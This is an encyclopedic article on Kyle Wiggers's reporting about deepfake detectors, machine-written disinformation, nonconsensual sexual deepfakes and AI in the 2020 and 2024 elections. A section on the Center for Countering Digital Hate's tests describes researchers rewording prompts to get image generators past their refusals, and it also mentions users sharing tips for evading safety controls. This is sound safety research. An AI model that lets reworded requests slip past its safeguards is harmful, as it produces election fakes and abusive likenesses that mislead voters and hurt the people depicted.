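# Kyle Wiggers's coverage of deepfakes, AI misinformation and election risks

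## Reporting on detectors and machine-written disinformation at VentureBeat, to early 2022

Kyle Wiggers is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for VentureBeat and then TechCrunch. He was a senior staff writer at VentureBeat until March 2022; Roush (2022), in *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*, gave March 28 as his first day in the new job. He joined TechCrunch as a senior reporter and became its AI editor in March 2025, according to Roush (2025), in *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*. He left for a communications job in June 2025, Roush (2025) reported in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*.

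A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI makes a person seem to say or do something they did not. Misinformation is any false information, and disinformation is false information spread to deceive. A detector is software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made a piece of media or text. It does not assess whether the content is true, since both people and AI can produce true or false content.

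Wiggers shared VentureBeat's AI beat with Khari Johnson, so not all of the site's deepfake coverage was his. In early 2020, VentureBeat surveyed the available detectors for text, video and audio and judged them "a viable short-term solution" in an arms race that was only beginning.

### How the detectors work

All of these tools look for traces that the generation process leaves in its output. The survey's main example for text was Grover, a language model that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built both to write fake news and to detect it (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). A language model produces text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. The team trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Given a headline, a date and the name of a website, it writes a matching article.

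To turn the generator into a detector, the team ran each article through Grover and trained a small extra layer to classify it as "human" or "machine" from the model's internal state at the end of the text. Training used 5,000 human articles and 5,000 generated by Grover. The largest version scored 92% on a balanced test set of 8,000 more articles, where guessing would score 50%. VentureBeat wrote that Grover could "pick out 92% of deepfake-written works", which is slightly different from what the test measured, the share of all articles, human and machine, that Grover classified correctly.

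Two traces distinguish machine-written text from human writing. A language model is trained on human text and never on its own output, so small oddities accumulate as it writes, and a long article drifts away from normal prose. Developers limit this drift by restricting the model to the most likely words, for instance those that together hold 96% of the probability. This creates the second trace, the complete absence of unlikely words. If *p* is the share of probability kept, a human writer uses only permitted words for *n* words in a row with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.96, that is under 2% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500.

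A detector can use the missing words only if it can closely estimate where the generator cut them off, and Grover can do this well for its own articles. The same reasoning explains its weaknesses. Accuracy fell to 71% when the smallest Grover classified articles from the largest. A detector trained on very few examples from the generator did no better than chance, though adding articles from a smaller version of the generator to its training raised accuracy to about 78%. More encouragingly, a detector trained only on Grover's articles recognised text from OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model 96% of the time.

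The Giant Language Model Test Room, a tool from Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, colours the words of a text to help a human reader judge whether a machine wrote it. At each position, a language model ranks possible next words by likelihood. The word that actually appears is coloured green if it ranked in the top 10, yellow in the top 100 and red in the top 1,000. Machine text tends to come out mostly green, while human prose has more mixed colours. *GLTR* (2019), the paper behind the tool, names as its core assumption that generators favour likely words. A forger could force in unlikely words to disguise machine text, but the text would lose coherence and a reader might notice.

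For video, the survey described a model from Berkeley and the University of Southern California that tracks "facial action units", such as a raised upper lip or the way a head turns during a frown. It identified manipulated videos with more than 90% accuracy. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who was developing a system of this type, told BBC Science Focus, in *Deepfakes*, that world leaders have distinct habits of movement, which get lost between frames because deepfake software concentrates on making each frame believable. The method has to learn those habits from footage of the person, so it offers little to someone who, unlike a president, has never been on television.

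There were fewer tools for detecting fake audio. One, Resemblyzer, represents the voice in a recording as a set of numbers and compares it with other recordings. Meanwhile, a system from the Chinese company Baidu could copy a voice from a 3.7-second sample.

The survey emphasized elections and fraud, but it also cited a count by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection services, in which 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic and featured women. Deeptrace had found 14,698 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, up 84% in seven months. Proving that a video was fake would not have undone the harm to most of those women.

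### One contest, two scores

Percentages like Grover's come from tests that the developers set themselves. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, was harder. Kahn (2020) reported in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* that the company hired more than 3,000 actors, produced 115,000 ten-second clips, applied deepfake techniques to about 85% of them and gave them all to competitors for training. Competitors then faced two tests, each with half its clips faked. The public test had 4,000 new clips made by Facebook. The private test had 10,000 clips that no competitor could see, half of them taken from the internet.

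In Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best score on the public test was 82.56%. The best on the private test was 65.18%, by a model from the engineer Selim Seferbekov. He had ranked fourth on the public test, and the runner-up had ranked 37th. Facebook's researchers were still somewhat encouraged, Kahn reported, because entries that did well on one test tended to do well on the other. The rankings are consistent with that, since 37th is a high place among 2,114 participants, but somebody who chose the top detector on the public test would have missed the one that did best on the private test.

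The published accuracy of 65.18% seems to be an average probability that Facebook calculated from the model's log loss, rather than the share of videos the model judged correctly. Facebook ranked entries by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the correct label of video *i*, its log loss over *n* videos is −(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*. A model that answers "50%" every time gets 0.693, and Seferbekov's got 0.42798. The geometric mean of the probabilities his model gave to the correct labels is therefore *e* to the power −0.42798, or 0.6518, which matches the published accuracy to four digits. If Facebook did publish this average, the share of videos judged correctly could have been higher or lower than 65%. The drop between the tests still holds, provided Facebook calculated both scores in the same way.

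News outlets differed in which of the two scores they reported. VentureBeat put 82% in its headline and left the private test out of its story. The figure came from Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, who told reporters that "the winning models were 82% accuracy". VentureBeat also linked the score to a set of 100,000 videos, roughly the size of the training collection. Kahn, in Fortune, opened with 65% and described researchers as "mostly groping in the dark". Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge* had 65% in the headline, and The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace* gave both scores. Facebook's own post included the lower score in its opening summary. Someone who read only VentureBeat's story would have thought the problem was much closer to solved.

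### Whose faces the detectors got wrong

A detector's average score can also hide higher error rates for some groups of people. In *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, a 2021 study from USC, Trinh and Liu tested three well-known detectors on faces sorted by race and gender. They trained the detectors on FaceForensics++, a standard research collection, and also trained some versions on "blended images", which are fakes made by merging two real faces. For the tests, they took photographs of real people from two labelled collections balanced by race. They then made 40,000 fakes for each group, blending only faces of the same race and gender so that a mismatch could not reveal the fake.

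In four of the five versions tested, error rates for men and women were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Race made more difference, and the widest gap between two groups was 10.7 points. According to the study's results table, that gap came from the standard version of a detector called Xception, which was wrong on 31.3% of white women's faces and 20.6% of African women's. Training on blended images made Xception far more accurate overall and reversed the pattern, with the highest error rate now for African men. That version also flagged 22.4% of genuine photographs of Asian women as fake, compared with 6.8% for white men.

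Trinh and Liu traced part of the problem to the training data. Most of the people in FaceForensics++ were white, and its fakes often placed a face on a person of another race or gender. A detector trained on such swaps can learn to associate certain faces with being fake.

VentureBeat's story on the study gave the 10.7% figure and rightly warned that one detector's overall accuracy of 90.1% hid the disparities, but it got some details wrong. It said that all the detectors did worst on Black faces, which was true only of those trained on blended images, and that they were most accurate on Asian women's faces, which was true of none. Further down, it quoted the researchers' statement that real profiles of Asian or African women were 1.5 to 3 times more likely than white men's to be mislabelled as fake. Weiss (2021), in a report that credited VentureBeat, repeated the conclusion that such systems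 were not ready for commercial use. In *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, Ju, Hu and colleagues (2023) proposed training methods that reduce these gaps, including one for data without race or gender labels.

### What later tests found

The weakness that Facebook's contest exposed has lasted. In *SoK*, Le, Kim and colleagues (2024), from South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested 16 leading detectors under three conditions. All 16 were publicly downloadable and had shown some ability to handle unfamiliar fakes. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing earns 50%.

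| Test material | Videos | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes the team made itself, with known tools | 54 real, 196 fake | Best two detectors averaged above 98% |
| Two public research collections | CelebDF and Facebook's challenge data | Detectors averaged 79.3% and 68.7% |
| Clips from Reddit, YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok, methods unknown | 513 real, 1,383 fake | No detector above 70% |

On the clips from social media, some detectors still scored above 84% on F1, another common measure, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right. But a detector could score 84.4% just by calling every clip fake, because there were 1,383 fakes and only 513 real clips.

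CSIRO (2025) announced the study in March of that year, reporting that none of the 16 detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. However, the detectors dated from 2019 to 2023 and included no commercial products. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) covered both open and commercial detectors, using 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated during 2024. The open detectors' AUC was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on earlier benchmarks. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), commercial tools did better but did not match human forensic analysts, and none reached 90% accuracy.

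Part of the explanation is that a reposted clip loses detail each time a platform compresses it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that every forensic method assumes the signal it relies on survives compression. The benchmarks are also partly responsible. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcuts, meaning quirks of a dataset that happen to separate real from fake.

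Ranking detectors reliably has remained difficult. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested existing detectors on AI-made footage of crises. For the six detectors with scores on a shared public benchmark, the correlation between their benchmark ranking and their ranking on the crisis footage was only 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order. In *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026), the version of a detector that looked best in validation made twice as many errors on held-out images as the version that looked worst. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends judging a detector by its performance under the worst conditions it will meet, because its average over familiar generators is a poor guide to that performance.

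Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes an experiment with about 2,200 people and 200 faces. People did no better than chance at telling real still pictures from fake ones, while one algorithm was right about 97% of the time. People did better than the machines on video.

Even a good detector can flag more real videos than fakes when fakes are rare. If a hypothetical platform receives 1,000 videos, 10 of them fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos will flag 9 fakes and about 50 real videos. Roughly five of every six flags will be mistakes. Overall accuracy will still be about 95%, though a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%. Contests in which half the clips are fake do not expose this problem. If the wrong flags fall as unevenly as Trinh and Liu found, some groups will have far more of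 their genuine videos held back than others.

### The GPT-3 column and the 2020 election

In September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, Wiggers wrote a VentureBeat column on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had opened to selected outside users that summer. He noted that automated accounts already spread propaganda. An Oxford Internet Institute report had found them doing so in 50 countries, and small networks of them had cast doubt on the results of Kentucky's 2019 election for governor. Wiggers wrote that these accounts were crude and mostly reposted or upvoted content, but that accounts able to write fluent text might do a lot more damage.

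His evidence for that step was a study by terrorism and extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, who had found that GPT-3 could convincingly imitate the writing of extremist communities with little effort or expertise from the user. The strongest statements in the column were theirs, and Wiggers quoted them at length. He then discussed remedies, including OpenAI's experiments with filters for toxic language and a Salesforce technique for steering a model away from it. He doubted that such measures would be enough, and relayed the researchers' call for industry, government and civil society to set standards together. His own conclusion was more guarded than theirs. He thought it unclear how much could happen before the vote, and wrote that such models "have destructive potential if not properly curtailed".

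The Middlebury researchers examined what a model could produce, but not whether the text would get past a platform's defences, find an audience and change minds. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*, criticised this type of research for seldom addressing those questions. Raterink, who had studied misinformation at the Stanford Internet Observatory, concluded that synthetic text had no impact on the 2020 election. The best models were hard to get and expensive to build, and the settings that made their text most convincing to people also made it easier for automatic detectors to catch. Platforms look for fake accounts largely by how they behave, so better prose would not have helped those accounts much.

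The researchers who monitored the election traced the great majority of misleading content to verified influencers and media figures. Any tally would miss undetected machine text, but this finding makes a large hidden campaign unlikely. Raterink suggested that a malicious actor's money might be "better spent on talking heads than on talking bots".

Deepfake videos were also a non-event. The only notable synthetic media Raterink found was an AI-generated profile picture for an invented person, used in a campaign against Joe Biden's son Hunter. In *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, Meneses (2021) listed many politicians, academics and security specialists who had predicted far worse, and proposed that the warnings themselves averted the danger. In his account, they led platforms to adopt rules against manipulated media, prompted new laws in California and Texas, and made the public more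 wary, while the difficulty of the technology also helped limit the threat.

The theory is appealing but hard to test, because there is no way to see what would have happened in the United States without the warnings. Meneses cautions against expecting the same outcome elsewhere. Some of his own material also points to a simpler explanation, that there was little reason to use AI because selective editing and lies worked well enough, cost almost nothing and were less likely to trip a platform's filters. Schroepfer had told reporters in June 2020 that deepfakes were "not currently a big issue" on Facebook and that he wanted to be ready in advance.

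The quiet election counts against the urgency of Wiggers's column but does not refute its warning, which was about what GPT-3 could do and included no forecast for November. Much of the protection in 2020 came from cost and restricted access. Raterink expected both barriers to weaken because training was getting cheaper every year and models considered large in 2021 would soon be within the general public's reach.

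## Faked likenesses and nonconsensual sexual images, 2022 to 2025

The barriers that Raterink expected to weaken fell quickly for pictures. In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which turned a written description into a realistic image but ran only on OpenAI's own servers. On August 22 the startup Stability AI released a comparable system, Stable Diffusion, as an open model, which anyone could download, run and modify. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) estimates the size of the whole model at about 4.2 gigabytes. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so a good home computer could run it.

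Developers train this kind of model by adding random noise to pictures and having the model learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. The procedure is the same whatever the picture shows, including a naked body or a real person's face. Any restriction has to come from which pictures developers train the model on or from other software around it.

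### Hosted services and open models

A company that hosts its model can put that software between the model and the user. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote that OpenAI blocked requests containing explicit terms or famous names, checked the finished images, suspended users who kept trying and updated its defenses as problems appeared. The three knew of no clear case of someone getting particularly offensive pictures out of DALL-E 2, though their evidence was mostly Reddit posts by people who had tried and failed.

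Stability AI also supplied a filter, switched on by default, and a license that forbade unlawful uses and made users responsible for ethical and legal use. But on a home computer, users could turn the filter off, and no company saw their requests or pictures, so Stability AI had no way to notice a breach of the license.

Stable Diffusion leaked on the message board 4chan before its official release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated August 17, records the leak and the pornographic deepfakes of celebrities that 4chan users made with the model. The entry lists only one report, a TechCrunch article from that month. Reddit soon banned several forums devoted to AI-made pornography under its rule against nonconsensual intimate imagery, which covers sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent.

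TechCrunch had warned about Stable Diffusion when only about a thousand researchers had access to it. It wrote that freely releasing the system's components "leaves the door open to bad actors" who could train them on inappropriate content (quoted in ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, 2022). This forecast was better than most forecasts about the 2020 election, because further training became the main way to produce fakes of particular people.

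A company that hosts an AI model can block harmful requests, but it may not do so. In January 2024, after sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, Microsoft changed its hosted image generator to prevent more of them. Grok's owner could also have blocked such requests at any time, but 404 Media reported in May 2025 that the chatbot, which is built into X, would undress women in public replies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites that report.

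The maker of an open model can improve new versions but can't change copies already released. Stability AI tightened Stable Diffusion's protections in July 2023, but users could remove the new protections or keep using older versions, according to Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*. The older version 1.5, from October 2022, still had more than 3 million downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Oxford researchers checked over two years later.

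### Gupta's warning and the Unstable Diffusion group

Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told Wiggers in 2022 that developers should think about a system's whole life, including use and monitoring after release, and plan controls that "can minimize harms even in worst-case scenarios". He gave the example of objectionable pictures in a victim's likeness, which he said could cause real trauma. Gupta repeated the remark in his own column that November and called it potentially prescient.

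The advice is hard to follow for an open model, since most controls that work after release require a host. On September 2, Wiggers and his TechCrunch colleague Amanda Silberling published "AI is getting better at generating porn".

The column *Unstable Diffusion* (Gupta, 2022) took its title from a group on the chat service Discord that used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images. Gupta studied related discussions on Reddit, not the Discord server itself, and found users trading tips on evading safety controls and saving images and models in case the server closed.

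His discussion of consent focused on models given extra training on pictures of one person. Platforms block uploads that match the digital fingerprints of known abusive images, but such a model can produce endless new variations that have no fingerprint on file. The victim has to keep debunking new fakes, some of them plausible because they show places the person really goes. Gupta saw little that victims could do to confront the makers or get the pictures removed. He added that the material also harms the moderators who must look at it.

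Gupta wondered whether the Discord server would last, but the group carried on. That December it sought $25,000 on Kickstarter to train a new model on 75 million images, a third of them photographs, according to GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter*. As Kotaku summarized TechCrunch's reporting, the group was frustrated that existing models made poor pornography and wanted a community to improve them. An administrator told TechCrunch that the server was an "ethical" space and mentioned how it handled requests for named people. Kickstarter suspended the campaign after 867 backers had pledged more than $56,000, Game World Observer reported. Even a strict rule about named people would have applied only on the group's own server, not to someone using a downloaded model at home.

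### The argument over open release

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that open release would take image generation out of the control of a few corporations and do the public more good than harm. He told TechCrunch that no billionaires, big funds or governments had a vote in his company, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. He said users were responsible for how they used the technology.

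Willison's post offers some support for this case. Within six days of the release, outsiders had built a Photoshop plugin and were turning crude sketches into detailed pictures. Willison had never been able to get the exact composition he wanted from DALL-E using text alone. He also had ethical doubts, but they were about artists whose work was used as training data without their consent.

Casper and colleagues saw no fundamental social value in general-purpose image generators beyond entertainment, and thought the benefits trivial next to the harm. That undervalues tools that designers and teachers have since found useful. Their comparison with older methods is more persuasive. Photoshop took skill and time, and earlier face-swapping software needed many pictures of the victim, whereas the new tools needed little skill or time and few pictures. They also blamed OpenAI, whose paper had shown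 competitors that such a system was possible and roughly how to build it. An unrestricted equivalent appeared less than five months after that paper.

Much of the disagreement is over whether a delay would have helped. Casper and colleagues conceded that AI generators of offensive content were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and argued that a delay would have given regulators time to prepare. Congress did not pass a law on the subject until 2025, so a delay of a few months would probably have changed little, though one of several years might have spared a lot of people. The three also suggested that lawmakers were slow because political attention went to deepfakes as misinformation, the kind most likely to hurt politicians, while police sometimes told victims of sexual deepfakes to "go offline".

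### Models made to depict one person

By the end of 2024, people were sharing ready-made models for faking particular individuals. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) counted these models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site that specializes in image models. They first collected the 34,439 Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", a label used almost entirely for photorealistic models of real people. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, though that figure doesn't measure how many people used the models or how many pictures they made.

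The team searched both sites for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. Flux is a newer open model from Black Forest Labs. After the team dropped rarely used models and plain copies, 15,349 remained. They judged by hand, from names and descriptions, whether each was meant to depict an identifiable person.

| Models meant to depict a real person | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
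| Based on Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 | 799 of 7,119 |
| Based on Flux | 186 of 1,286 | 1,085 of 3,072 |

About 96% of these roughly 2,080 hand-checked models depicted women. That figure doesn't cover all 34,439 models, but 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also depicted women. Deeptrace's 2019 figure, also 96%, was the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic. The gap between the two sites is probably somewhat exaggerated, because on Civitai the team examined only small add-on models, the type most often used for deepfakes.

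The number of models meant for sexual images is less certain. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags, and many chose pornographic performers as their subjects. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they could not test what the models produced. During the study, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image models.

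Most, but not all, of the subjects were famous. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Much of this growth happened because adapting a model takes little memory and few photographs. An image model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, and retraining all of them takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation leaves these tables unchanged and learns a small correction to each. For a table with *d* rows and *k* columns, the correction is the product of a *d* by *r* table and an *r* by *k* table, where *r* is small, so training involves learning *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. If *d* and *k* are both 1,000 and *r* is 8, that is 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The original model can already draw people, so the correction only has to capture one person's appearance. Some uploaders said that 20 photographs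 had been enough, fewer than many people have posted of themselves online.

One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, so banning a few accounts could remove many of them. Civitai had also shown that it could enforce a rule. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models meant to depict real-looking minors. But its policy on adults restricted the sample pictures on a model's page without forbidding models of people who had not consented. Hugging Face did forbid content published without the consent of the people shown, yet it hosted nearly 200 of the hand-checked models.

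Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, 404 Media reported. The outlet also reported, in an article listed by *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), that a credit card processor had cut the site off. Models of real people remained available elsewhere. Another 404 Media article from that year, cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), reported that Hugging Face was hosting 5,000 nonconsensual ones. The counting methods differ, but this number is so much higher than the Oxford team's that some uploaders had probably moved to Hugging Face.

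### One photograph and a sound clip

In February 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, described a video system called OmniHuman-1. It takes a single picture of a person and a recording of speech or song, and produces a video in which the person appears to perform it, with matching lip movements and gestures.

Earlier systems of this type learned from much less footage, usually under 1,000 hours. Sound helps predict how a mouth moves but is little help in predicting posture, lighting or the camera, so developers discarded clips in which these varied too much. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniHuman-1*, used such clips by first training the model to animate a picture from a text description, which can be done with almost any footage of people. They added sound and then body poses in later stages. Only 13% of their 18,700 hours of video, or about 2,400 hours, was clean enough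 for the stages with sound and poses. TechCrunch rounded the total to 19,000 hours and noted that the footage came from "undisclosed sources", according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance's Deepfake Tool Creates Convincing Videos From One Photo*.

TechCrunch judged that ByteDance's OmniHuman-1 could produce "perhaps the most realistic deepfake videos to date", as quoted in ETCentric's *ByteDance's AI Model Can Generate Video from Single Image* (2025). The caution was justified because ByteDance had not released the system and had picked the public samples itself. The paper offers better evidence. On a test with half-body videos, OmniHuman-1 scored 7.44 for matching lips to sound, against 6.63 for the best earlier system. It also led on nearly every other measure, though an older system beat it on one measure of video realism for faces. These automatic scores don't measure how often viewers would be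 fooled. Because a single photograph doesn't record how its subject moves, detectors that learn a politician's habits of movement, like those Farid worked on, might still catch such a video.

Public products soon overtook ByteDance's OmniHuman-1. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generated video with synchronized speech from a written description. ByteDance published a successor, OmniHuman-1.5, that August. In September, OpenAI launched a video app that could insert a user's own likeness into new scenes.

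### Voluntary commitments and the Take It Down Act

The US government first asked companies for voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which the White House announced in September 2024. They came from Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages widely used for AI training. All six agreed to source their data responsibly and guard it against such material. All but Common Crawl agreed to test their models for abusive output. Adobe, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed to remove nude images from training data where that suited the model's purpose. The commitments carried no penalties, and they did not cover the two model families in the Oxford study because neither Stability AI nor Black Forest Labs took part.

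Congress went further with the Take It Down Act, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and became law on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and it covers both real images and convincing AI-made fakes. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Websites and apps built around users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirements.

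This gives victims some of the recourse that Gupta found missing, but images can spread widely in 48 hours. One post of the Taylor Swift images had more than 47 million views before X removed it. The duty to look for identical copies also does little when a model can make a slightly different picture every time.

Free-speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected mainly to the removal rule. A person requesting removal must state a good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual, but the act sets no specific penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no right of reply. American copyright law, which has a similar takedown system, provides for both. A platform can be penalized for wrongly leaving an image up but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith, so deleting is safer. Critics expected people to exploit this to get journalism,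 satire and lawful pornography removed. President Trump gave them an example when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, welcomed the criminal provisions but shared the worry about removals. Its position suggests that the dispute was more about safeguards than about whether to protect victims. Congress could have copied those safeguards from copyright law.

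The act also does not cover much of what people do with these tools. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which would exclude many of the pictures in which Grok put women in bikinis. It punishes publishing a fake or threatening to, but not making one in private. Hawkins and colleagues had urged regulators to act against people who create or use models of other people without their consent. Sharing such a model is not in itself a crime under the act, and Civitai banned them under its own rules.

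## Generative AI and the 2024 elections

More than 50 countries were due to vote in 2024, and convincing fakes had become cheap to make. The warnings of 2020, including Wiggers's column on GPT-3, now looked more plausible. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, expected a "tsunami of misinformation", according to Fortune (2023), though he said he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. The Munich Security Conference noted that the World Economic Forum ranked AI-generated falsehoods second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis that year. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) cites a Pew study in which 82% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would be used to spread fake information about the presidential candidates.

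*AI is supercharging election disinformation worldwide* (Swenson and Chan, 2024) describes some real cases that had already occurred. Days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, audio clips spread in which the leader of the liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. In New Hampshire, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice urged people not to vote in the January primary. A political consultant was behind the calls and said he wanted to publicize the danger.

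Some researchers thought the attention to AI was misplaced. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) argued that the main technological threat was the spread of false and hateful content through social media, regardless of how it was made.

### Testing the image generators

In March 2024 TechCrunch covered *Fake Image Factories*, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse and disinformation. The Center's researchers wrote 40 prompts about the US election. Half were for pictures of Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, such as under arrest. The other half were for scenes that could pass as evidence of fraud or voter intimidation, such as ballots in a dumpster.

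Researchers tried every prompt on four image generators in February 2024, for a total of 160 tests. They first entered the prompt as written, then reworded it five times to get past a refusal or get a more realistic picture. A test counted as a failure of the tool's safeguards if either round produced a misleading image. To count, the image had to match the basic idea of the prompt, and at least two of three researchers had to agree that it looked realistic and could mislead people.

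| Image generator | All prompts | Candidates | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft's Image Creator | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| Stability AI's DreamStudio | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus | 28% | 0% | 55% |
| All four | 41% | 24% | 59% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate published all of these figures except DreamStudio's 30% and the combined 24%, which can be calculated from the others. The two zeros are the most useful result because they show that Microsoft and OpenAI could stop their tools from depicting the candidates, at least when testers had only one day's practice at evading the filters. A limit of the technology therefore does not explain Midjourney's 65%.

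Scenes of voting are harder to block because they contain no famous name or face. Many are also harmless unless someone adds a false caption. One of the Center's prompts asked for hundreds of people waiting in line to vote, which is an ordinary sight in an American election. A company that refused all such requests would also turn away teachers and news illustrators.

DreamStudio rarely refused a request, and its score was fairly low mainly because the researchers rejected many of its pictures as unrealistic. A version of the model that made more realistic pictures under the same weak rules would have scored worse.

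The 41% is also higher than the chance that a single request will succeed, because each prompt had up to six tries. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶, and 41% would need a *p* of only about 8%. This is only an illustration, since the real attempts were not independent. The rate over several tries is still relevant, because a persistent user needs only one good picture. ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic images from the original prompts, and its safeguards failed only after the testers reworded them.

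The test is good evidence of what a determined user could get from these tools. It did not measure how many people would see such a picture, believe it or vote differently because of it. The Center also looked for signs of real use and found one AI-made picture of Trump at a cookout with up to 369,500 views in posts that carried no fact-check. The picture seems to have come from a parody account, and the view count does not distinguish people who were fooled from people who were amused.

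The Center's other evidence was weaker. It reported that the number of user-written fact-checks on X mentioning AI images had grown by an average of 130% a month over the year to January 2024. Steady growth at that rate would mean a 22,000-fold increase in twelve months. The figure is probably an average of monthly changes, which a few jumps from a tiny base can push very high.

Shortly after the report, Midjourney announced that it intended to ban pictures of Biden and Trump. The Center for Countering Digital Hate then tested Midjourney and ChatGPT on six American and European politicians. In *AI election misinformation* (2024), it reported that Midjourney still produced misleading images in 40% of all tests and 50% of those involving Biden or Trump. Trivial changes to a blocked prompt were sometimes enough to get around the block. ChatGPT failed 3.3% of the time. Midjourney did not respond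 to a request for comment, according to Dawn. The 50% rate for Biden and Trump is lower than the 65% rate for candidates in February, but the two tests used different prompts.

Harmless prompts about less famous people gave more reassuring results. In spring 2024, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, led an experiment with 8,700 images of German candidates for the European Parliament. His team used prompts such as a candidate giving a speech on Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Kayser-Bril wrote in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that the tools rarely produced realistic likenesses and sometimes drew geese for a candidate named Alexandra Geese. The models had probably been trained on far fewer pictures of these candidates than of American presidents. This gives local politicians only limited protection, because an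 add-on model trained on 20 photographs can produce a realistic likeness.

### The companies' accord

Technology companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the Munich Security Conference on February 16, 2024. PBS reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) that executives from Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok attended, and that twelve other companies, including X, also signed. The Munich Security Conference later listed 27 signatories, including Stability AI but not Midjourney.

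The companies promised to assess their models for risks, try to detect deceptive election content on their platforms and respond to it in a way consistent with free expression. They also promised to share what they learned with each other, publish their policies, consult outside experts, support public education and work on ways to mark AI-made content, such as C2PA's provenance standard.

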